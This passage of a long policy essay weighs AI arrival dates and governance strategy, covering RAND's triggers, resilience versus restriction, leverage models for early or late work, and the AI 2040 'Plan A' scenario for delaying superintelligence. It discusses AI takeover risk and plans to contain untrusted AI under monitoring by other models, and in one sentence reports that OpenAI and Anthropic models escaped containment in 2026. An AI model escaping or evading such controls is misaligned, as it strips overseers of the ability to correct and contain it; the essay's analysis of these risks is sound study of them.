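| Loud warnings | People who ignore the next warning, and criminals who got ideas from this one | Politicians who learn of the danger from an attack |
| More expert officials | Wasted salaries | Emergency rules written by people who don't understand AI |

Many people think governments should plan for an early date, because being unprepared is worse than being prepared too soon. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this argument. They want security policies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since an evaluation laboratory built too early is a much smaller problem than a dangerous capability that catches everyone by surprise. But they warn that the same reasoning, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution. People also tend to underestimate the downsides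 of acting early, because these are spread widely and appear slowly, while a disaster has obvious victims.

Winter and Bullock's argument for spending is open to this objection. They write that even if there is a 95% chance the money is wasted, a 5% chance of some benefit would justify it a thousand times over. A measure with a 5% chance of working breaks even if success is worth 20 times its cost, so for the spending to be justified a thousand times over, success would have to be worth 20,000 times the cost. For a $10 billion programme, that is $200 trillion, more than a year and a half of the world's economic output. Preventing a catastrophe might be worth that much, but "some" benefit usually wouldn't be.

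Their conclusion holds without the larger figure, because expert officials would be a bargain even at 20 to 1. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a measure does harm. That chance is small for hiring but large for a badly designed licensing system, which is why Winter and Bullock would spend freely on capacity but are wary of restrictions.

Waiting has also become harder to defend because even the later forecasts for advanced AI now fall much sooner than they used to. In *“Long” timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls a 2016 post in which 8,500 words went to justifying a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. At that time, she observes, "we'd better prepare" and "that would be a waste of time" were both sensible positions. By 2025, according to an abstract of her post, industry leaders and traditional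 sceptics mostly gave dates between three and twenty years away. Forethought similarly notes that the average time until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 in five years.

Some forecasts are later than Toner's range, including the 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. But a sceptic who expects human-level AI in twenty years has a reason to start now on institutions that take years to build. In the first section's example, delaying a three-year project lowers the chance of finishing in time by nearly the same amount under Forecaster A's forecast as under Forecaster B's.

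### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also regard as "normal" despite how much both changed the world. Before a new capability affects the economy, companies have to build products, reorganise their work and deal with regulation. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". If that is right, governments will have time to see how AI affects jobs and respond.

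Slow adoption offers little protection against misuse, because a criminal does not have to reorganise a company before launching an attack. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about misuse in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepts their view of AI's effect on jobs but thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor think the important question about misuse is whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Governments can help defenders by investing in resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and recover from them.

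When worms first spread across the internet, people paid researchers to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster, rather than restricting computers. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and their use became mainly defensive even though anyone can download them. Schools, hospitals and power grids now need similar help defending against AI attacks. In biology, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also stop attackers who never used AI.

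They argue that restrictions depend on a single chokepoint. Nuclear controls could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, yet they still took inspections, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. In their view, AI has no equivalent to enriched uranium, and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions could usefully give defenders those months to prepare. To gain much more time, governments would have to license models and perhaps control what researchers publish.

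Barnett would dispute part of this, since frontier training still depends on scarce chips. Both sides expect such controls to weaken, but they disagree about whether to use them before that happens.

Better security helps a hospital no matter when transformative AI arrives, but building resilience takes time because it requires new laws, public money and cooperation between many organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is bad at this kind of work, which they think explains the appeal of restrictions that a president can impose alone. If transformative AI arrives in 2027, most of the work will be unfinished. Resilience also offers much less protection against a superintelligence that its developers cannot control, or against a small group that uses AI to hold power. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response from 2026, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's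 original essay is popular because people would like it to be true. It may be right about that, but the essay's popularity is not evidence that it is wrong.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between the normal-technology view and the *AI 2027* scenario. Agreement on policy is easier to find. Narayanan and Kapoor's May essay lists transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that both camps support, and notes that the federal government has yet to act on them.

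### RAND's triggers in late 2026

Governments that hold back need to know when to stop. Sarma and colleagues propose triggers for rethinking, such as AI systems completing software projects lasting several weeks without human help, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They write that if either happened, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind late dates.

The evidence on long software projects is poor. METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time. In May 2026 it warned that its results were unreliable above 16 hours, or two working days, so its tests could not have shown whether a model was ready for a three-week project.

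How much of AI research is automated depends on what counts as automation. In September, Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its own research AI was doing.

| Meaning of "automated" | Latest evidence | Over half? |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes the code | Most of the code at some leading companies | Yes |
| AI leads the work while people supervise | 26% at Anthropic in August, up from under 1% in February | No |
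| AI works with full autonomy | 0% at Anthropic | No |

If the 26% rose in a straight line, it would pass 50% in about February 2027. But Anthropic made these ratings with its own models, and a few months of data are a poor basis for a forecast.

Narayanan's most recent statement on the subject was his September response to the chart. He argued that delegating a task to AI differs from automating it, and that automating tasks need not speed up research progress. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects people to remain essential for work that nobody can specify well enough to hand over. Relying on people for that work would slow down AI research even if AI performed every well-defined task.

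Other sceptics, including Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, pointed to OpenAI's data to argue that very rapid self-improvement was not close. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Naam's reasons included that AI could automate only short pieces of OpenAI's research and that progress showed no sign of speeding up. METR's November report on Anthropic is evidence against the second reason. But METR estimated how much AI had sped up the research, not how much of it AI had automated, so the report does not settle whether RAND's trigger has been met.

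Sarma and colleagues anticipated some of this difficulty and advise against letting such indicators trigger an automatic response, because experts argue about what a threshold means once AI reaches it. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests meant to last for years, without much change in policy. The indicators are meant to prompt a fresh assessment, which is a modest standard, and the evidence as of late 2026 meets it. Two of the table's three rows are below half, but the middle one has risen fast enough that planners who assume a late date should re-examine that assumption.

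### If the signal comes too late

The main objection to radical optionality is that by the time the danger is clear enough to justify strong rules, there may be no time to make them. Winter and Bullock use similar reasoning when they warn that governments cannot wait for unmistakable evidence before building capacity. That reasoning also applies to the rules that preparation is meant to make possible.

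They can reply that preparation lets governments respond faster. Suppose that governments start writing rules when the automated coder appears and that superintelligence is the point of no return. On Eli Lifland's estimates of how long takeoff would last, an unprepared government that needs three years has a 40% chance of finishing in time. If a prepared one needs only a year, its chance is 70%. That is a large improvement, but the remaining 30% chance of failure is also large, and someone who thinks failure means extinction will not willingly accept it.

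The calculation assumes that officials notice the automated coder on the day it appears. A six-month delay would reduce the prepared government's chance by 7 or 8 percentage points. Existing reporting laws may not prevent such a delay. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the institute where Winter and Bullock work, finds that American state laws may be ill-equipped for events like the Hugging Face attack and that the EU's duty to report them has important limitations. Two other incidents, in May and June 2026, became public only after that attack. Confidential reports to a federal agency would help by letting officials see evidence like the material Anthropic removed from METR's report.

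A prepared government also needs the power to act. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out any large expansion of emergency powers, because a government could use them against its critics. They cite the Trump administration's dispute with Anthropic, in which officials appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish an American company over a contract. Their caution is reasonable, but it means the proposal would help a government detect danger much more than stop it. They accept that preparation may eventually not be enough, and they expect strong regulation to become politically inevitable if transformative AI is imminent and the dangers are plain. Events in the autumn of 2026 are discouraging on that point, since Trump was still opposing global rules in Shenzhen two weeks after METR's report.

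Politics can also weaken the agencies meant to hold the expertise. A reader commenting on Bullock's article points to a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president, and fears it will make building an expert staff very difficult. Another reader praises the proposal for separating the power to act from the decision to use it, but thinks the decision is the harder problem.

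If-then rules are the proposal's best answer, because Congress could pass a rule while the danger still seemed remote, and it would take effect once its condition was met, without another vote. RAND's warning about trip wires applies here too, since a badly chosen condition might never be met or might shut down harmless work. An agency allowed to adjust the condition could correct such a mistake, but it could also weaken the rule under pressure from a president or the industry.

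In his September note, Narayanan says he thinks people can stay in control without approving every task, provided they can check the research at enough points. He sees the danger in AI improving AI in a closed loop without those checks, and he considers this a better target for regulation than a compute threshold. One promising rule would forbid companies to close the loop without permission. It would restrict nobody until a company wanted to do so, whether in 2027 or 2045, and cheaper training would not weaken it. Enforcement would require inspectors inside the company, because a closed loop could run for weeks before outsiders saw a new model.

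## Dividing money and people between early and late dates

Winter and Bullock want governments to hire expert officials, who would be useful whenever transformative AI arrived. But many other kinds of work suit some arrival dates much better than others. A researcher has one career and a foundation has a limited budget, so both have to decide which dates to work towards.

Planning for the most likely date can be a mistake, because the same effort may do far more good on another one. *Leverage* is how much good a given effort does if AI arrives at a given date, leaving aside how likely that date is. The weight a date deserves is therefore

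weight = probability of the date × leverage of work aimed at it.

Suppose a lawyer thinks AI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2035, and expects a year of her work to do three times as much good if it arrives in 2028. Multiplying each probability by the relative benefit gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for 2028 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for 2035. She should plan her work for 2028, although it is half as likely.

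Many people in AI safety believe that work aimed at early dates has more leverage, because few people are working on the problem yet and an AI takeover is more likely if transformative AI arrives early. The philosopher William MacAskill and Mia Taylor questioned this in a January 2026 Forethought note, the source of the first section's sketches of worlds in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. They compare the leverage of work aimed at each date without considering how likely each date is.

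### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to lower the risk that AI takes over, for example through alignment research. The other is to make the future better if no takeover happens, for example by preventing a small group from using AI to seize power.

Call the chance of avoiding a takeover *p* and the value of the future without one *V*. If we count a future under AI takeover as worth nothing, the expected value of the future is *p* × *V*, the area of a rectangle with width *p* and height *V*. Work against takeover widens the rectangle and adds

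Δ*p* × *V*.

Work on the rest of the future makes the rectangle taller and adds

*p* × Δ*V*.

A project that does both adds Δ*p* × *V* + (*p* + Δ*p*) × Δ*V*, because the extra height (Δ*V*) also covers the new width (Δ*p*).

For example, if *p* is 80% and *V* is 100 units, raising *p* to 81% adds 1 unit, while raising *V* to 101 adds 0.8.

The usual argument for early dates is based only on Δ*p*. It may well be easier to reduce the risk of takeover in 2027 than in 2035, but each point of reduction is worth less if the people who stay in control are more likely to waste the future.

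### What the future is worth on each date

MacAskill and Taylor estimate that, if no takeover happens, the future is worth 30–50% more if AI research is automated in 2035 than if it is automated in 2027, and 55–90% more than if it is automated in 2045.

They give several reasons to prefer 2035 to 2027. Takeoff would probably be slower, so institutions would get more warning and could use AI systems still under human control to help them respond. Science and philosophy would have eight more years to progress. Governments would also have experience working with AI, although propagandists and makers of biological weapons would have had the same eight years to practise.

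Waiting also has disadvantages. It makes China more likely to lead, which MacAskill and Taylor expect to make the future worse because an authoritarian government would control more of it. The world would also spend longer in a period when AI can help somebody engineer a pandemic but cannot yet prevent one, and when great powers may fight over who gets superintelligence first.

The appendix to Forethought's note quantifies these reasons. It assumes that most of the future's value lies in reaching a nearly ideal outcome, which requires people to avoid four kinds of failure. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of avoiding each failure, given that people had avoided a takeover and the failures listed above it in the table. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate, then MacAskill's.

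| Condition | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never gain control of nearly everything | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| No other great catastrophe | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57%, 16% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| People reflect well and strike good bargains | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
| All four multiplied together | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.16, 0.042 |

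MacAskill is much more pessimistic than Taylor, but only the ratios between dates matter here. Dividing 0.27 by 0.21 gives 1.29, and dividing 0.068 by 0.044 gives about 1.54, which is where the 30–50% comes from. The note gives Taylor's 2045 figure as 0.14, but her four estimates multiply to 0.16. With that correction, the future is worth about 60–75% more on the 2035 date than on the 2045 date, and the comparison between 2027 and 2035 does not change.

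For her first row, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over the rest of the world in the 2027 case and, if it does, a 22% chance of a coup that concentrates power. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining such a lead, and a 50% chance that its lead would concentrate power. The total risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%. In the 2035 case, the American coup risk falls to 10% but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 30%. These changes nearly cancel out, leaving a total of about 21%.

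The result therefore depends heavily on her view of China. If a Chinese lead were no more likely to concentrate power than an American one, the same calculation would give 79%, 92% and 94% for the three dates, and each later date would look better than the one before.

Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the two rows about values and reflection. If those rows were the same for both dates, arrival in 2035 would make the future only 4% more valuable on Taylor's figures and 6% more on MacAskill's. Taylor calls her numbers in both rows "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is especially unsure about reflection. They also say they could easily have found 2027 to be the best date if they had made the estimates on a different day. Their general point that *V* varies with the date is convincing, but the 30–50% figure is too fragile to base a career choice on.

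### The break-even

Work on an early date and a late date has equal weight when

*P*₂₀₂₇ × Δ*p*₂₀₂₇ × *V*₂₀₂₇ = *P*₂₀₃₅ × Δ*p*₂₀₃₅ × *V*₂₀₃₅,

where *P* is the probability of each date. If both dates are equally likely, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case is worth as much as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. If 2027 is twice as likely, 0.65 to 0.75 points are enough.

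| Probability of 2027 compared with 2035 | Reduction for 2027 that equals one point for 2035 |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 2.6 to 3.0 points |
| Equally likely | 1.3 to 1.5 points |
| Twice as likely | 0.65 to 0.75 points |
| Four times as likely | 0.33 to 0.38 points |

For the invented forecasters, probability matters more than the difference in *V*. Forecaster A gives a 65% chance of arrival by the end of 2029 and a 20% chance in the following five years. If *V* differs between these two periods as it does between 2027 and 2035, A should aim at the earlier period even if work aimed there removes only half as much risk as work aimed at the later one. Forecaster B gives 12% and 18%, so B should aim early only if that work removes about twice as much risk. Someone who shares Jurkovic's forecast can therefore accept every number in the appendix and still follow his one-year plan.

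### Researchers who can start now, and funders

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers can probably achieve the extra 30–50% of risk reduction needed to favor 2027 if the early and late dates are equally likely. The risk is higher if transformative AI arrives early, so there is more to remove. Governments and large foundations will also have had less time to get involved, which makes each person who already understands the problem harder to replace.

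Money is less useful at short notice. A foundation would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027, because new organisations take time to build and researchers take time to train. If it had until 2035, it could expand its grants gradually. If takeoff is slow, there may also be a long period when it can hire AI systems that do research at a human level and remain under control. It could then pay for a thousand copies of one good researcher, which is impossible with humans.

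Resources can also grow in the meantime. According to Forethought, the effective altruism community, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, has grown by 10–25% a year. At that pace, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. But other people's resources would also grow, and the best opportunities might be gone by then. A funder saving for 2035 should also be wary of holding shares in today's leading AI companies, since a later date leaves more time for a crash or a rival to destroy their value.

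MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise people who can work on takeover risk immediately to focus on the early end of a two-to-ten-year range of arrival dates, and funders to focus on the later end. But a student who starts a four-year doctorate in January 2027 can do almost nothing to help if transformative AI arrives that year, even if an experienced researcher could do a lot of good.

### Improving a future without a takeover

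For work on improving the future beyond preventing AI takeover, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend focusing on transformative AI that arrives more than ten years from now. This work is wasted if AI takes over, and they think people are more likely to prevent a takeover if transformative AI arrives later, when more money and knowledge would be available. A slower takeoff would also make it easier to use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger ones, which works badly if each new system is far more capable than the last.

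One reason points the other way. Today's models learn first from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to give them human values. Superintelligence in 2045 might instead come from a different method, such as training AI from scratch to win strategy games, and could be harder to align.

MacAskill and Taylor are also unsure whether people could improve *V* more if transformative AI arrives late. Researchers have spent only a few years studying some dangers in depth, including AI-assisted coups, and may find better remedies with another decade. But many people in AI safety now work at the leading companies or know people who do. They would probably have less influence over a government project, and less still if the leading developer were Chinese.

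The higher chance of avoiding a takeover can, on its own, favour late dates only to a limited extent. That chance cannot exceed 100%, so if it is already 80% in the 2027 case, a later date can increase the value of the same improvement by at most a quarter. If it is 50%, a later date can at most double the value. A modest loss of influence, or a modest difference in how likely the two dates are, could cancel a gain of a quarter. The case for aiming at 2045 is therefore much stronger for people who think an early takeover is likely.

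### Reasons to aim early

Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts appeared in the first section, thinks most people should concentrate on early dates. He sees about a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years. He also thinks work on early dates has more leverage, because few people are doing it and the risk is higher if AI comes soon. People know roughly which companies, methods and politicians will matter in that case, so they can aim their work more precisely. He suspects they also think more clearly about a danger that is close and concrete.

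He expects work aimed at early dates to remain fairly useful if AI arrives late, and work aimed at late dates to be less useful if it arrives early. This is plausible for a method of monitoring AI agents, which researchers can keep improving for years, but less so for a close relationship with one company's current leaders. One critic replied that plans for early dates can also do harm, since companies such as Anthropic have used the expectation that powerful AI is coming soon to justify building it themselves.

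Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should go towards improving futures without a takeover, and that work aimed at later dates may have more leverage there. He rejects both claims but says he is very uncertain. MacAskill and Taylor also favour early dates for experienced people working on takeover risk, so his main disagreement with them is narrower than it looks.

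Oscar Delaney's *What timelines to act on* lists considerations on both sides. One reason to focus on early dates is that it is easier to switch from early dates to late ones than the reverse. If 2027 passes without transformative AI, people can make a new plan, whereas someone who prepared for 2040 has no time to adapt if it arrives in 2027. In favor of late dates, many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence later, and some projects require a series of steps that nobody can rush. Those who find the Trump administration unreceptive may also do better to prepare for a later government.

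Two more of Delaney's considerations depend on how dangerous someone thinks AI is. A person who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may still think most of the danger comes from an unusually early arrival. Suppose AI has a one-in-five chance of arriving very early, and that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if it does and 5% if it arrives later. The early case adds 6 percentage points to the total risk and the later dates add 4, so the early case accounts for 60% of the danger. A person who thinks an early arrival almost certainly means disaster should instead work on later dates, where people have a real chance of success.

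Both conclusions follow if effort improves the odds of success by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds raises a 1% chance of success to 2%, 20% to 33%, 70% to 82% and 95% to 97%. Effort helps most when the outcome is in doubt and little when success or failure is nearly certain. Two people with the same forecast of dates can therefore reasonably focus on different dates.

### Ord's 2014 paper and a model that followed

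People were debating when to do this work before anyone expected AI to automate research by 2027. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord described a problem he called nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help, so a researcher who starts decades early may spend years on the wrong problem. He thought research done in 2014 on a specific danger might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

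Other work is more valuable early. A movement heading in the wrong direction should find out soon, and people who acquire skills early can use them for longer. An hour spent recruiting might eventually produce a hundred hours of other people's work. In July 2014, surveys of experts put the median date for human-level AI at 2040 or 2050, so Ord recommended spending the next decade mostly on setting direction, building skills and growing the field, and leaving most research on specific risks until afterwards. That decade is over, so even on Ord's original schedule, research on specific risks should now take priority.

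Ord later credited Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason to do more direct research early. If the danger comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it, so each extra hour of work will matter more. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) develops this into an early version of the leverage rule, in which the value of work equals the probability of facing a problem times the chance that a little more work solves it.

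The model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, so each doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success. The benefit of one extra unit of work is then proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is the total effort the problem will receive before people need the solution. If the late problem will receive ten times as much effort as the early one, an extra hour on it does a tenth as much good.

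Cotton-Barratt compared AI that arrives within 20 years with AI that arrives 20 to 70 years away, using estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Their median answers made the early period 0.22 times as likely as the late one. Early work would be 1.5 times as well aimed, and the late problem would receive 10 times as much effort. The value of early work compared with late work was therefore

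0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

He also tried a model in which work attracts more work, so any increase today keeps growing. In that model, only the effort spent so far matters. The researchers thought the late problem had received three times as much effort as the early one, so early work was worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as late work. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two results, which would make early and late work roughly equal in value.

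The inputs varied so much that, in the first model, combining everyone's lowest answers gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153. The forecasts have also shifted a lot since 2015. If the two periods were now equally likely and nothing else had changed, the models would give 15 and 3, both favouring early work. But Cotton-Barratt's "early" period runs to 2035, so his models don't help in choosing between 2027 and 2035.

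### Campos's two sets of strategies

By December 2022, some people in AI governance expected AGI within a decade. In *AGI Timelines in Governance*, Siméon Campos (posting as simeon_c, 2022) divided strategies by whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030.

| | AGI before 2030 | AGI after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | A company already trying to (85%) | More companies compete (90%), and some governments (80%) |
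| Chips | Few suppliers (60%) | More suppliers (90%) |
| Better strategies | Work with companies; recruit senior researchers and very motivated young people | Build a wider community; work with governments and with researchers in China |

Campos also thought that people who expect an early date should accept riskier projects. If a necessary organisation has good but imperfect founders, a funder with plenty of time can wait two years for better ones, but one who expects AGI before 2030 should probably fund it now.

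He thought there was a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect before 2030. By a strong effect he meant something like a law that forces companies to disconnect their best models from outside networks during training. Haydn Belfield replied that governments would play a central part if anyone came close to advanced AI, though he doubted this would happen by 2030. He compared AI with cyber warfare, where private firms do much of the development but states direct it. He also noted that the EU's draft AI Act contained duties for general-purpose systems.

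Belfield was right that the EU would regulate these models. But OpenAI and Anthropic tightened the isolation of their systems in 2026 after their own models had escaped, without any government ordering it. Campos's doubts about strong national policy therefore look reasonable so far. His advice to avoid publicising the dangers of AGI, in case governments joined the race, no longer applies, because he meant it only for a time when governments knew little about AGI.

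### Who should hedge

A reader, alexrjl, objected that people should have a spread of probabilities over arrival dates rather than "a timeline". Moving the median by two years, alexrjl argued, usually adds or subtracts only a few percentage points from the chance of AGI by a given year. Risky projects that look good only if AGI comes early may then do more harm if AGI comes late than good if it comes early.

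The point about the median holds for a broad forecast but not a narrow one. If Forecaster B moved every date two years later, the chance of arrival by the end of 2029 would fall from 12% to 5%. The same shift would lower Forecaster A's estimate from 65% to 40%, which is enough to change a plan.

Campos agreed that the field as a whole, and especially its funders, should prepare for many dates. Although he expected AGI fairly soon, he wanted somebody to pay for AI safety work in China. But he thought one person, or even one organisation, would give up too much by optimising for every date. He argued that each should choose a year and aim to solve their part of the problem by then.

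Ord makes the strongest case for considering a wide range of dates in *Broad Timelines*. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He argues that well-informed experts disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range, and that many of them are very unsure. When he wrote, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Kokotajlo now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, but other forecasters still disagree with him, so Ord's main reason for a wide range remains after METR's November report.

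Ord wants governments and universities to hedge much more against an early date. He worries that people already working on AI safety may be betting on an early date rather than just hedging against it. They may undervalue projects that need five years or more, such as founding a research field. In 2009 he and MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities and now has over 10,000 members. When he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to establish the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

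The value of such long projects depends on the forecast. A five-year project that starts in January 2027, like the security programme discussed earlier, has a 27% chance of finishing in time on A's forecast and an 81% chance on B's. If it is worthless when it finishes late, then to be the better choice it must do more than 3.7 times as much good as a project with immediate benefits on A's forecast, or 1.2 times as much on B's. Ord's belief that long projects are often still the best choice is therefore reasonable on B's forecast and his own, but A should choose them far less often.

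A whole field could also use Cotton-Barratt's assumption about effort to divide its work. If each doubling of effort adds the same chance of success for every date, the field does best by dividing its total effort among the dates in proportion to probability times *V*. If Taylor's estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045 represent three periods, the shares would be as follows.

| Arrival | Share of total effort, A | Share of total effort, B |
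|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2029 | 64% | 14% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 25% | 26% |
| After 2034 | 11% | 60% |

This is only an illustration, and it covers takeover risk alone. Neither forecaster would devote all their money and people to one date, because a few more people achieve more by preparing for a neglected date than by joining the many already preparing for another.

The shares include all the effort that people will make before each date. People working in the 2030s can supply much of the effort for a late arrival, but only people working now can prepare for an early one. Even B should therefore give early dates more than 14% of today's direct research. Some projects for a late arrival must still start now to be ready in time, such as training students or building an AI safety community in China.

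An individual can specialise within such a plan. Delaney suggests that staff at AI companies and officials in important posts concentrate on early dates and that high-school students concentrate on late ones, even if they all share the same forecast. But a person's leverage also depends on how many others have chosen the same date. Delaney proposes measuring how the AI safety community divides its effort, and Ord admits that he does not know the full portfolio. Without that information, many people could respond to the same report by switching their focus to 2027, leaving too few working on later dates.

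## AI 2040: a plan to delay superintelligence

The people building AI could decide to build it more slowly, so governance work can try to delay its arrival as well as choose which arrival dates to prepare for. Amodei has asked for an extra year or two, and the AI Futures Project wants about ten.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. In July 2026, the project released its alternative, *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *Plan A* describes, year by year, how the United States and China could postpone superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and their three co-authors call it a recommendation rather than a prediction. They chose the policies they wanted and then tried to forecast the results. They think most AI policy proposals fail when somebody tries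 to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal works, so they tested their own this way.

*AI 2040* puts the chance that governments will follow its plan at 3–15%, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), a company blog post.

### The deal and its dates

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the plan at length in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The main steps are as follows.

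| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree not to race. They declare their chips and pause new training while they negotiate |
| 2030 | Without the deal, developers would have built superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | Training speeds up again under a shared limit on capability, which both countries raise together |
| 2033 | Citizens begin to receive $25,000 a year each from the growth that AI produces |
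| Mid-2030s | Both countries pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people |
| 2040 | People give AI they trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

Neither country trusts the other, so each inspects the other's data centres. The project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

Every leading company must also publish its training methods and let outsiders study its models. Dozens of companies around the world can then catch up, and anyone can point out a dangerous technique. The companies keep their model weights secret because criminals could misuse a published model and a hidden project could use it to start its own intelligence explosion, according to the project's reasoning quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*. In the scenario's default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months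 after AI that outperforms the top human experts.

Publication is also meant to slow research, since a company has less reason to pay for a new algorithm if its rivals can use it at once. AI would then improve mostly through additional chips. In the discussion under its announcement, the AI Futures Project says it prefers this because the deal is supposed to be reversible, and people can destroy chips but not published algorithms. However, publication may not slow research much, because it attracts talented researchers and the first company to use an idea still gains something. A commenter reports that Romeo Dean, a co-author, has conceded that regulators would have to do most of the slowing.

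AI 2040 calls its means of enforcement "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country builds its new data centres where its rival could most easily seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move to take China's data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to keep them out of American hands. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia, so neither country could leave the deal and keep the computing power it had built under it.

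Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) had previously proposed that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. Their proposal relies on such sabotage already being easy, whereas Plan A has both countries deliberately make themselves vulnerable.

### What the plan assumes

AI 2040 states what its plan depends on and, for most of its assumptions, explains what would change if they were wrong.

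| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The American government chooses wisely, while other governments pursue their own interests | The plan does not start |
| The United States stays ahead of China in AI | China has less reason to sign, and the United States has more |
| Hidden projects are a serious danger, inspections work, and so does the threat to destroy chips | Countries should not build so many new data centres |
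| Guards and monitoring can contain AI as capable as top human experts | Countries should pause at a lower level |
| Researchers can then solve alignment within a couple of years | The pause has to last longer |

A 2029 deal would also come too late, because the project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development. AI 2040 uses 2029 because a scenario needs dates, and it calls for governments to adopt something like Plan A soon. But Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years. Even if the two countries signed in January 2027, they would have to rely on simpler inspections until 2028 or 2029, which are the most dangerous years in the project's forecast.

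### What the extra years are for

In an interview summarised by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, Kokotajlo gives three uses for the delay: solving alignment, spreading the benefits of AI and keeping a few people from gaining unprecedented power. Some of this work takes years no matter how many people work on it, and some could wait for better AI.

Safety research takes time because many of its steps depend on earlier ones. In Plan A, companies first learn to contain AI they do not trust. They keep it in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and AI systems from other companies monitor everything it does. Researchers deliberately create misaligned models to test these defences. They then use the contained AI to make later models more honest, and hand most alignment research over to AI only after that.

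Alexander expects this last stage to provide tens of billions of researcher-years of work. That labour can't shorten the earlier stages much, because nobody can rely on an AI's safety research before checking that the AI is honest. He allows about ten years for work with genius-level AI, but the scenario's dates leave only about five, from the mid-2030s pause to 2040.

Institutions also take time to grow. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argues that a government agency can't easily more than double its staff in a year. At that pace, the EU's unit of 36 AI evaluators would need five years to pass 1,000.

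The same commenter imagines an Indian company that publishes a new method in too little detail. Other companies copy it before American officials understand it. Months later, tests suggest the method may make AI more deceptive, but by then the president is busy with a war. The commenter doubts that regulators could slow research by more than half this way, and would rather they controlled chips. The story is a good reason to recruit the officials before the deal begins, since under Plan A they would face hard decisions within two years of signing.

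Some work could be left to AI. But in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that alignment is not the only problem that matters, although many people who expect superintelligence think aligned AI would solve the rest. They expect AI that can do research to drive a century of technological progress in a few years, which would force people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse. Some of the resulting problems will arise before superintelligence can help, and some opportunities to deal with them will close early.

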